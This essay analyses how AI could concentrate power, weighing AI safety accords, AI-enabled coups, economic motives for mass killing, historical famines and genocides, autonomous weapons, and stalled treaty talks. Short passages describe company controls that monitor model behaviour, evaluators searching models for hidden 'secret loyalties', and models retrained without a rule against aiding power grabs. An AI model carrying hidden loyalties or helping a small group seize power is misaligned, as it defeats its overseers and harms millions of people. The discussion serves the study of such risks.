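The most prominent American check is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

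1. Controls that monitor each model's abilities and behaviour, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor that checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Trump AI accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the draft, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*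 (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These controls are meant to catch AI that does something its owner does not want, not AI that helps a president or chief executive carry out a coup. The board committee comes closest to a check on the chief executive, but Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace its directors.

Some outside assessors now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.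 The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that such access should make secret loyalties easier to find. But the assessors can only report what they see, and the companies can end the arrangements.

The government also tests models. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that these companies agreed to let the Commerce Department assess early versions of their models before release. This may help against a company that hides a dangerous model, but not against a government that wants to misuse one. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026), from advocates of public-interest AI policy, asks Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing the most advanced models. It objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Secret early access for one branch of government is a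 mild form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

Some rules on AI are binding. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and protects employees who report dangers. Neither law limits how much computing power one company may own or sets rules for who may command an AI army.

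Companies can also train AI to refuse. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If the training works, the models could refuse as the conscripts in Algeria did. However, a company's leaders could train another version without that rule.

### Likelihood, harm and reversibility

Parts of each path to concentrated control are already visible, but the most dangerous steps are projections.

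| Path | Visible by late 2026 | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Company ownership | Five companies own most AI computing power. | One company gets so far ahead that no rival can catch up. |
| States that no longer need citizens | The labour share is falling, and governments use software to decide on benefits. | Governments live mainly on AI profits and rely on AI for policing and defence. |
| AI-enabled coup | AI can hack widely used software, and researchers can hide behaviour in a model. | AI replaces most soldiers and officials and obeys a small group. |

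Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to replace most soldiers and officials in some democracy by 2050, a 40% chance that, if it can, a group with access to it tries to seize power, and a 30% chance that such an attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives a probability of a coup of about 7%. With ranges of 40–80%, 15–60% and 10–50%, the probability could be anywhere from 0.6% to 24%.

The other likelihoods in the next table are also rough judgements. They overlap and should not be added together.

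| Outcome by 2050 | Likelihood | Harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer companies own most AI computing power for ten years in a row. | 70% | Higher prices and more political influence for the owners | High |
| Mainly because of AI, voters in most rich democracies have much less influence over their governments than in 2026. | 25% | Hundreds of millions of people lose much of their political voice. | Low to medium |
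| A small group uses AI to seize power in a country that is now a democracy. | 7% | Millions to hundreds of millions of people lose their political rights. | Low |

None of these outcomes kills anyone by itself, but unaccountable rulers can make other disasters worse. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, where voters and newspapers punish governments that let people starve. Between 1959 and 1961, tens of millions of people probably starved in Mao's China while officials hid the failure of his policies. A ranking should count such deaths as neglect. Whether rulers would also kill deliberately depends on their motives.

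Company power is the easiest to reverse. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which had dominated American oil refining. A court could do the same to a cloud company if the government was willing and able to enforce the ruling.

Dictatorships are harder to undo, but they have usually ended because the leader died, the elite split, the army refused to shoot or the economy failed. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after Francisco Franco's death. AI could make each of these endings less likely. Machines would not refuse to shoot, an automated economy could keep running during a general strike, and AI officials could go on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions.

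## Whether an elite that no longer needs workers would have a reason to kill them

A ruler with an automated army might be able to kill most of the population but have no reason to. Popular versions of the extermination scenario tend to move from "the elite no longer needs workers" to "the elite will kill them" without giving a motive.

An elite that no longer needs workers has lost one reason to keep them alive, but that does not give it a reason to kill them. A dentist in Toronto has no economic need of a particular village in Bolivia, but does not want anyone there dead. Killing also takes effort, makes enemies and horrifies most people. An elite that stopped caring about everyone else would find it easier to ignore them than to kill them, even if some then died of neglect.

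An AI company does not have to feed its former employees, so it can save money by dismissing them without killing them. Leontief's horses were in a different position. Many were slaughtered once tractors arrived, because a farmer had to feed an idle horse and could sell its carcass. Even so, people still keep horses, and a comment under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* suggests that they do so because they enjoy riding.

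### When killing pays

Economists have studied when rulers gain from killing part of their own population. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, model a country in which one group holds power and another has a claim on the national income. Killing members of the other group leaves fewer people to share the income with, but the dead no longer produce anything. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely under four conditions:

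- **Large resource rents.** Rents are what oil, gas or diamonds earn beyond the cost of extracting them.
- **Low productivity of labour.** The rulers lose little when workers die.
- **Polarisation.** Large, opposed groups divide the society.
- **Limits on how rulers share the rents.** Laws or agreements stop them from simply keeping everything.

An invented example shows how the first two interact. A ruling group of 6 million people shares a country with another group of 4 million. Oil brings in $10 billion a year, which the country divides equally among its people, so the second group receives $4 billion. The rulers also collect taxes and profits from the second group's work.

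| Rulers' yearly earnings from each member of the second group | Earnings lost if the group dies | Oil income gained | Net gain to the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $8 billion | $4 billion | −$4 billion |
| $1,000 | $4 billion | $4 billion | $0 |
| $100 | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | $3.6 billion |

In this example, the elite gains materially from killing someone once that person's share of the oil is worth more than their work. The example leaves out the resources needed to kill people, the risk of losing a war, and the elite's conscience.

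Requiring rulers to share oil income can give them a reason to kill the people they would have to share it with. Rulers who can already keep all the oil gain no oil income by killing anyone. In August 1993, Rwanda's government signed an agreement to share power with Tutsi-led rebels. Extremists who stood to lose from the agreement helped organise the genocide of the Tutsi that began the following April.

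Esteban and his co-authors tested the model by comparing countries and then by comparing ethnic groups. Both comparisons supported the predicted role of oil, gas and diamonds, along with other main predictions. This is good evidence that material incentives matter, but it does not separate the motive for killing from other causes. Oil money also buys weapons and attracts rebels, and countries where labour produces little are usually poor, with weak courts and frequent wars. A later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2016), describes mass killings as planned acts by groups in power, which is a reason to look for motives instead of treating the killings as outbursts of hatred.

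### How far the model fits an automated economy

AI could push two of these conditions to an extreme. Rulers would lose almost nothing when workers died, and most income would come from machines, much as a petrostate's income comes from wells. A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* drew this parallel in response to another participant's claim that a state cannot kill most of its people without collapsing. The commenter replied that it can if it lives by extracting and selling natural resources.

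A basic income would add a third condition. If the law required the owners of AI to pay 330 million Americans $20,000 each, the annual total would be $6.6 trillion, and the owners would save money if there were fewer recipients. But an elite able to kill 330 million people could almost certainly stop paying them instead. Courts and voters strong enough to enforce the payments could probably also prevent a massacre. Saving money is therefore a motive for killing only in the narrow range of cases where an elite can kill people but can't deny them their share. Rwanda's extremists were in roughly that position, because their opponents had an army and foreign governments were pressing for the power-sharing agreement.

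The study also involves different groups of people. It compares ethnic groups, each with rich and poor members, and a large ruling group can recruit many supporters who hope for a share of what is taken. In the extermination scenario, a few thousand owners kill everyone else, including their compatriots, friends and cousins. The model fits a government that lives on AI profits and faces one hostile region or ethnic group much better than it fits the killing of most of humanity.

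### Land, and why trade may not protect people

Economists often answer fears that workers will become useless with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia bakes all the buns and Sylvania makes most of the hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. By the same logic, people would still have something to sell to the owners of superior machines.

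*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage does not guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. Suppose a machine can do an odd job for $3.01 a day. A person might get the work by charging $3, and both sides would gain, but if food and shelter cost $5 a day, the person would still starve. Comparative advantage applies to everyone alive today, yet about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished.

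Ricardo's argument also assumes that both parties survive and keep their property. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the European settlement of America, where settlers could have traded with Native Americans but often did better by taking their land. Suppose a field feeds five people whose combined work is worth $2,000 a year to its owner, and solar panels there would earn $10,000. The owner gains more by evicting them than by trading with them. Eviction turns into killing if they resist or have nowhere else to go.

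Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives reasons why people may fare better than horses did. Engines could replace a horse almost completely, whereas AI and people have different strengths. People can also use new technology, which makes their work more valuable. Finally, people own the AI and will spend part of the profits on things other people make. He considers a better outcome plausible and supported by history, but not mathematically certain. The ownership argument applies least to the extermination scenario, which assumes that only a few people own the AI.

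Land is a believable motive for killing people only if the elite wants a great deal of it. A few thousand people cannot personally use a continent, but an economy of machines might keep expanding until it competed with farms for space and energy. This is close to Frase's condition of scarcity. An elite could avoid the conflict by building in deserts, at sea or in space, if that were cheap enough.

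### Fear of revolt

In Frase's scenario, the rich kill the poor because they fear them. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, explains that nobody had to fear horses because a horse is physically strong but "its social power is zero", and horses did not rebel when they were sent to the glue factory. Unlike horses, people can organise, and Turchin expects AI to give them capable leaders by taking work from highly educated people.

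Turchin is most worried about lawyers. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law, as did Lincoln and Gandhi. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 per 1,000 in 2010, and Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. In his view, societies with many ambitious, educated and jobless young people usually have a revolution, a civil war or both. Peter Mott, a reader of his blog, objected that America has no unusually large young generation and no inspiring revolutionary story. Turchin accepted the point about age but thought other causes mattered more. His rule also calls for some caution, because most rich countries have greatly expanded their universities since 1950 without a revolution.

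Social power can protect people, since an elite that fears unrest has a reason to share. But it also makes them a threat to that elite, unlike the horses that machines replaced. The danger of mass killing would probably be greatest during the transition to an automated army, when an elite has enough drones to attack but not enough to feel safe. Before then, a massacre could set off the revolt the elite fears. Afterwards, a revolt would have little chance, so the elite would hardly need to kill everybody to prevent one.

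Frightened governments also tend to kill selectively. In 1982 the Syrian army crushed an uprising in the city of Hama and killed thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands. The government wanted to frighten the rest of the country, so it had to leave those people alive.

### Ideology and cruelty

Nazi Germany killed people partly because they could not work. Between January 1940 and August 1941, it gassed about 70,000 people from psychiatric hospitals and homes for the disabled under a "euthanasia" programme. Doctors selected victims using forms that recorded their capacity for work, and officials calculated how much food and money the killings saved.

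The Nazis murdered these patients partly because they believed that disabled people endangered the health of the German race. Cost alone does not explain the murders, because other countries at war were also short of food and hospital beds and did not gas their patients. After relatives and clergy protested, Hitler halted the gassings, but doctors kept killing patients by other means. The case shows that uselessness can become a reason for murder when rulers already believe that some lives are worthless.

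Such an ideology might also develop because it is convenient. European Christians found religious and racial arguments for slavery as American plantations came to depend on it. An elite that resented paying for billions of people could persuade itself that those people were parasites. But an elite that could ignore everyone else would have less to justify than slaveholders, who needed to defend a practice that made them rich.

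Cruelty is a weaker explanation for extermination. A sadist wants living victims, and a ruler who craves admiration needs an audience. Either could make life terrible for billions of people without wanting them dead.

### The small cost of sparing everyone

If AI made its owners extremely rich, they could keep everyone else alive for a tiny share of their wealth. Rudolf Laine, in an essay on capital after AGI that is otherwise pessimistic about power, calculated that if American billionaires' wealth grew about 70,000-fold, they could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 by donating 1% of it. That growth is roughly 16 doublings, which would take 160 years at one doubling a decade, or eight years at one every six months.

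Keeping people alive costs far less than making them comfortable. If it cost $1,000 per person per year, keeping everyone in the world alive would cost $8 trillion a year. American billionaires owned roughly $6 trillion when Laine wrote, so they could not have paid for even one year. If their wealth doubled seven times, the yearly cost would be about 1% of it, and after 16 doublings it would be about 0.002%.

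These figures assume that what people need stays affordable. Laine measures wealth by how much of it people could live on, and farmland cannot double 16 times. Agriculture uses more than a third of the world's land, so food could become very expensive if machines competed for it. However, a human body runs on about 100 watts, which Yudkowsky notes comes to 800 gigawatts for all of humanity, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Crops capture sunlight inefficiently, but a society with cheap robots and energy could grow food on much less land.

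Even if keeping people alive takes very few resources, someone must want to provide them. Yudkowsky makes this point about a superintelligent AI that surrounds the Sun with solar panels. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce its energy by 0.000000045%, the same fraction as $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, but Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who might like it. Yudkowsky is writing about machines that do not care about people at all, and he grants that Arnault could easily spend the money on something he wanted.

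Most people care a little about strangers. Americans give only about 0.1% of their national income to charities for international causes, but 0.1% of the billionaires' wealth after 16 doublings would pay the $8 trillion bill almost 50 times over.

One owner willing to pay for everybody would be enough. If there were 100 owners and each had an independent 5% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one would pay is over 99%. But if each also had an independent 1% chance of wanting everyone else dead, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. Whether a larger elite is safer therefore depends on whether its members could stop one another from killing.

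Weaker owners would have selfish reasons to try to stop the killing. According to a comment on *The benevolence of the butcher*, a capitalist's wealth consists almost entirely of legal titles, which have value only while others enforce them. If the strongest owners could kill the poor and take their land, the weaker owners might reasonably expect to be next.

### Whether power would make rulers worse

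Seth Herd, who works on AI safety, is unusually optimistic about unlimited power in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) He argues that most of the suffering rulers have caused came from greed, competition and ignorance. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for income, and Herd thinks few did it for pleasure. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rival to fear, no need of anyone's labour and an honest adviser, and so could be generous while giving up almost nothing. Herd therefore expects that secure power would make most rulers better over time.

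He puts the chance of a good outcome under one secure ruler at 90–99%, and the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1–10%. He says he is very uncertain, because nobody has ever held such power. His account of the past fits the Congo well, where Leopold's agents were violent because they needed people to collect rubber. Robots would have removed that motive. His account does not fit the Holocaust, in which Nazi Germany murdered millions of people, including many useful workers, despite being short of labour.

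Herd wrote the essay as part of a 2026 debate with a writer called cousin_it about the dangers of powerful AI that takes orders from only a few people. Cousin_it expects an elite with such power to mistreat everyone else. Herd concedes that sociopaths are overrepresented among the powerful, so a ruler's goodwill can't be assumed even if most people have some. A commenter adds that comfort often makes people complacent. An all-powerful ruler might resemble a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and never has a reason to grow up.

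These replies are good reasons not to trust anyone with absolute power, but most of them are reasons to expect neglect or oppression rather than mass killing. A complacent ruler who never thinks about the poor may let them starve but will not bother to organise their deaths.

### The English enclosures and a slow squeeze

People who expect an elite to discard everyone else gradually often cite the enclosures, which turned England's common land into private farms. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* (2022) reports that from about 1700, the owners of three-quarters of an area's land, measured by value, could ask Parliament to enclose all the common property there, even if other residents objected. By about 1900, private owners held virtually all of rural England.

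The pessimists point out that villagers lost a way of life, that the authorities killed some of those who resisted, and that many families remained poor and landless. Their opponents reply that England then industrialised and living standards eventually rose for every class. The research supports part of each case. Heldring and his co-authors used a feature of the parliamentary process to separate the effects of enclosure from other differences between places. They found that enclosure raised both crop yields and inequality in land ownership.

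The descendants of those villagers became better off in large part through wages, because factories, mines and railways needed workers. If AI did that work, the landless would have to rely on votes, charity or ownership instead.

A modern version might resemble Moravec's scenario, beginning with a basic income that buys a little less each year. People would have fewer children, some would riot, and the government would shoot some of the rioters. The population could shrink enormously over a century without anyone deciding to exterminate it. Enclosure is a much better precedent for this than for a planned massacre, since the landowners wanted the land and had no reason to kill the villagers.

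### Rivalry between elites

An elite with rivals has less freedom to be generous. Suppose two states could each grow by 50% a year if they spent nothing on their people. If one of them diverts a fifth of its investment to its citizens, it grows by 40% a year, and after ten years its rival is twice as large. The slower-growing state might cut that support for fear of losing a war, even if its rulers are fond of their citizens. But if supporting citizens takes only 0.1% of investment, the gap after ten years is about 0.3%, which is too small to force either state to cut support.

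War would give an elite a more direct motive to kill. The other side's people may support its army, occupy valuable land or be useful as hostages, so even an elite that protected its own citizens might kill a rival's citizens. This is why Herd fears several rulers with competing AIs more than one secure ruler. But under a single ruler, nobody would be left who could stop that ruler from killing people, which is the danger cousin_it emphasises. Both think it would be better to build neither kind of system.

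### Conditions that make the motive plausible

The table gives the chance that an elite already in control of an automated economy and army would want most other people dead, and not merely be indifferent to whether they live. The figures are rough judgements and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Situation | Chance that the elite wants most others dead | What would supply the motive |
|---|---|---|
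| The elite is secure and has plenty of land and energy. | 0.5% | An extreme ideology or a very abnormal ruler |
| The elite fears a revolt or a rival, but resources are plentiful. | 3% | Fear, with an ideology that treats everyone else as an enemy |
| The elite is afraid, and land or energy is scarce. | 10% | Fear and ideology, plus a real gain from people's deaths |

If these situations have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the overall chance is about 2.5%. The last row could matter out of proportion to its 10% probability, because a frightened elite in a crowded world is also the most likely to act quickly. A wish to kill many members of one rebellious or rival group is much more likely in every row, perhaps 20% overall, because it requires no hatred of humanity in general and rulers have had such motives before.

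## Whether mass killing could be carried out, and how often it has happened

An elite that wanted to kill most people would need a way to do it. Governments and armed groups have killed civilians many times on a smaller scale, and those cases show when they do it and how much help they need.

### How often mass killings begin

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the Early Warning Project, which estimates each year where a new mass killing is most likely. The project counts a mass killing when an armed group deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians in its own country within a year because they belong to a particular group, such as an ethnic, religious, political or regional one.

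The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) put the average rate of mass killing at about 1.4% of countries a year. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities*, an article on the December 2025 edition, gives one or two countries a year, or 0.6% to 1.2% of the 168 assessed. Both figures include killings by rebels and militias as well as governments, so the rate for governments alone must be lower, perhaps 0.5% to 1%.

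If one or two new mass killings began each year, 24 to 48 would begin from 2027 through 2050, even if AI contributed nothing. The project leaves out killings across borders, such as those by Russian forces in Ukraine, because it finds them harder to forecast.

*Conflict Trends* (2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) report reposted by Transcend, counts almost 76,500 deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians in 2025, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Governments committed almost 5,900 of these killings, or about 8%, and armed groups in Sudan committed most of the rest. PRIO also counts 65 conflicts involving a government in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946.

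The risk varies greatly between countries. In the 2024 assessment, only Chad, Sudan, Myanmar and Pakistan had more than a 10% chance of a new mass killing within two years. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* ranks Myanmar first for 2025–26, followed by Chad, Sudan and India. The Wire reports a 7.5% risk for India through the end of 2026. China is 27th, and the United States is not in the top 30. Those two countries have most of the world's AI computing power, so the elites most able to automate an army live in countries where mass killing has recently been less likely than in Chad or Myanmar.

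The project's model uses about 30 variables and does not rank them. In the countries near the top of the 2024 list, the same few variables account for most of the risk: an earlier mass killing, a coup in the past five years, leaders who approve of political murders, many battle deaths, and a large population. Rich, stable democracies have mostly avoided mass killing.

These predictors may not be causes. A large population, for example, does not make anyone kill. The forecasts are also imprecise. About two in three of the countries that later had a new mass killing had been among the model's 30 highest-ranked. South Sudan rose from 86th to 18th in one year because the project made small adjustments to the model, even though the country's data had barely changed.

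None of the variables measures whether rulers need their people's work, so the model cannot test the central claim of the extermination scenario. The closest variable is a rating of how far political power depends on wealth.

### War, threatened rulers and ideology

Two political scientists have looked more directly at causes. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Barbara Harff compared 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder, for which she set no minimum number of deaths, began during 35 of them, or 28%. Six conditions distinguished those 35 from the others with 74% accuracy:

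- a severe political upheaval
- an earlier genocide or political mass murder
- a ruling elite drawn mainly from an ethnic minority
- an exclusionary ideology, meaning a belief system that justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people
- autocratic government
- little foreign trade

In *Final Solutions* (2004), Benjamin Valentino studied larger cases, with at least 50,000 intentional deaths within five years. He argues that a small group of leaders usually chooses mass killing as a means to some other end, often after milder methods have failed. He thinks hatred between groups is a poor explanation because such hatred is common and mass killing is rare. In a study of wars between 1945 and 2000, Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay found that governments were most likely to commit mass killings of civilians when they faced a strong guerrilla army with wide public support.

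Harff gives more weight to ideology and Valentino to strategy, but both find that mass killing usually happens when rulers are fighting for survival or trying to remake society by force. This pattern fits an elite that fears revolt much better than one that is rich, secure and indifferent. In the economic model of motive discussed earlier, oil and mineral income is also a cause.

### Whether anyone has killed an unneeded majority

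No modern government is known to have set out to kill most of its own people because it no longer needed their work, though two cases come close in different ways.

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million people, about a fifth to a quarter of the population. It drove city dwellers into the countryside and told them that keeping them was no gain and losing them was no loss. Although it treated individual workers as replaceable, it depended on their labour as a group and put them to work growing rice and digging canals. Many died of hunger and exhaustion.

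In German South West Africa, now Namibia, settlers wanted the land of the Herero people. After the Herero rebelled in 1904, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops to shoot every Herero man found in the colony and to drive out the women and children. Perhaps 65,000 of 80,000 Herero died. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had objected to exterminating them, partly because the settlers needed their labour, but he did not stop Trotha. The German government later withdrew the order but forced many survivors to work in camps, where thousands more died.

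The Herero case supports part of the fear, because economic need was one of the arguments for keeping people alive, and an automated economy would remove that argument. But the killers were foreign conquerors at war with people they considered racially inferior, whereas the fear about AI is that a few thousand owners would kill their compatriots.

Past rulers all depended on workers and soldiers, so the absence of a closer case is weak evidence about a world without human labour. Most governments have not murdered the old or the severely disabled, whose work they did not need, so economic uselessness alone has rarely been enough to lead to mass killing. The Nazi killing of psychiatric patients was an exception. However, the old and disabled had relatives who were economically useful, as pensioners do today.

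### Famine and death by neglect

Governments have let far more people die without planning to kill them. In Ireland, a disease destroyed most of the potato crop from 1845, and about a million of its 8.5 million people died over the next seven years. More than a million emigrated.

The British government showed that it could feed the hungry in the summer of 1847, when its soup kitchens fed about 3 million people a day. It then closed the kitchens and left relief to local Irish taxes, which the poorest districts could not pay. It also refused relief to anyone who occupied more than a quarter of an acre, so families had to choose between their land and food. Many landlords evicted poor tenants to replace them with cattle. The government spent about £10 million on relief, much of it as loans, compared with almost £70 million on the Crimean War a few years later.

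Irish nationalists such as John Mitchel accused Britain of deliberate extermination in the Irish famine of the 1840s, and Tim Pat Coogan revived the charge in *The Famine Plot* (2012). Most historians of the famine, including Cormac Ó Gráda, reject it. They conclude that ministers believed in free markets, feared that aid would make people idle and cared too little about the Irish, but had no plan to kill them. By the definitions used here, most of the deaths were caused by neglect.

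The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule in India, killed 2 to 3 million people. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had only about 5% less food than the average of the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice faster than rural wages. Suppose a labourer earns 10 rupees a month and needs 20 kilograms of rice. At 0.25 rupees a kilogram, the rice costs half his wage. At 1 rupee, even if the shops are full, he can buy only half of what he needs.

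Critics such as Mark Tauger think that Sen relied on poor crop statistics and that plant disease caused a much larger shortage than he estimated. Historians also disagree about why Winston Churchill's government refused repeated requests to ship more grain. Madhusree Mukerjee blames Churchill's contempt for Indians, while his defenders point to the wartime shortage of ships.

Both sides can accept that the authorities and employers gave Calcutta's factory and government workers subsidised food because the war effort depended on them. Farm labourers and fishermen got little until it was too late. This matters for AI because, when food was short, the state first fed the people it needed.

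Whether a famine is neglect or killing depends on what rulers do to keep people from food. In 1932 and 1933, Stalin's government seized grain from starving Ukrainian villages and stopped peasants from leaving to look for food. At least 3.5 million people died in Ukraine. Historians dispute whether Stalin meant to destroy the Ukrainians as a nation, but stopping starving people from leaving is much closer to killing than failing to send them help.

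### How far democracy protects people from famine

Sen's claim that functioning democracies avoid famine has held up well. India had repeated famines under British rule but has had none on the scale of Bengal's since independence in 1947. During a severe drought in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government employed nearly 5 million people at the peak so they could buy food from elsewhere.

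The food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 are possible counterexamples, because people starved under elected governments. Sen's defenders can reply that those democracies functioned badly, but that reply makes Sen's claim harder to disprove. Even so, neither crisis killed nearly as many people as the Bengal famine.

Elections are much less effective against slow deaths. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that India's higher everyday death rate compared with China's meant that as many extra people died every eight years as had died in China's entire great famine. Newspapers and opposition parties take up famines but seldom chronic hunger. Voters may also ignore deaths abroad, such as those researchers expect from recent cuts in foreign aid.

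Mass death by neglect would be much more likely under full automation if citizens lost both their wages and control of the government. A rough estimate is a 5% chance (range 1% to 15%) that AI causes at least a million deaths by neglect in a single country by 2050.

### Why killers have needed help

Large massacres have usually required many people. Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide, in which at least 500,000 Tutsi died. That is about one participant for every three victims. At that ratio, killing 8 billion people would require more than 2 billion participants. Even at one participant for every hundred victims, it would require 80 million.

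Valentino stresses that a small, well-armed force can kill a very large number of unarmed people, and that most of the public need only stand aside. The consciences of individual killers have also given victims little protection. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men told them to shoot the Jews of Józefów in Poland and said that the older men could refuse. Only about a dozen accepted the offer. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the shooting avoided it, and the others killed about 1,500 people.

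Soldiers are more likely to refuse to kill when the victims resemble their own families. In February 1917, troops in Petrograd fired on crowds protesting about bread and the war. Some of the same soldiers mutinied the next day, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Refusal does not always prevent a massacre, though. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him, found other officers, and killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

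Refusal protects people best when a government needs many units and cannot choose them all for their loyalty. Suppose an operation needs 20 units and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If machines do most of the work and the government needs only two crews, that chance falls to 19%. Soldiers who see one unit disobey may join it, so real refusals are not independent, and large armies are even less reliable for a massacre.

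Nuclear weapons have already reduced the number of people needed to carry out mass killing. About 12,000 warheads exist, and a few leaders and their crews could use them to kill hundreds of millions of people. Nobody has used one in war since 1945. However, they are a poor tool for an elite that wants to keep the land, and other nuclear states might retaliate.

### What autonomous weapons and surveillance can do

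The United Nations describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Some simple ones, such as ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles, are decades old. Newer systems can also attack people, but humans still do much of the work.

| System | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in Ukraine | Software can steer a drone to its target after jamming cuts the radio link. | An operator usually chooses the target, and crews prepare and launch the drone. |
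| Lavender, an Israeli military database | It rated people in Gaza as likely militants. | Officers approved the strikes, and pilots carried them out. |
| China's policing platform in Xinjiang | It combined personal data and flagged people as suspicious. | Police questioned and detained them, and guards ran the camps. |

Human approval can become a formality. In 2024, +972 Magazine quoted Israeli officers who said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to check each target independently.

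Fully autonomous attacks on people may already have happened. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed someone by itself.

Surveillance also makes it harder for soldiers to refuse orders. Disobeying is less risky for a soldier if others do the same, so soldiers who want to refuse need to find out whom they can trust. Software that reads their messages and tracks their movements could expose them before they act.

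According to leaked Chinese government documents, Xinjiang's policing platform flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps that they called training centres. Checking that many people by hand would have taken far more staff. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers to watch 16 million people. They still could not save the government in October 1989, when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not fire.

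Armed machines would still need people to build, transport, repair and supply them. Those people could refuse, as soldiers can, and a small group of technicians may be harder to replace than infantry. An elite would stop depending on them only if robots did all of this work. It would also have to keep rivals from hacking or destroying the weapons. Killing most people on Earth would require defeating or recruiting every major army, including those with nuclear weapons. A massacre in one region would require far less, and partly automated forces could make one easier long before full automation.

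### Talks on human control of military AI

No global treaty specifically bans or limits autonomous weapons. A conference of the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can veto a decision. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

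The final text became weaker overnight. Early in the week, most countries had backed a plan to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

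Government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and countries will then decide whether it is binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules.

Even a binding agreement under this convention would leave a gap that matters for the extermination scenario, because the convention does not cover riots and similar unrest. A government could argue that it did not apply to drones used against protesters. The convention covers wars between countries and, for members that accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars.

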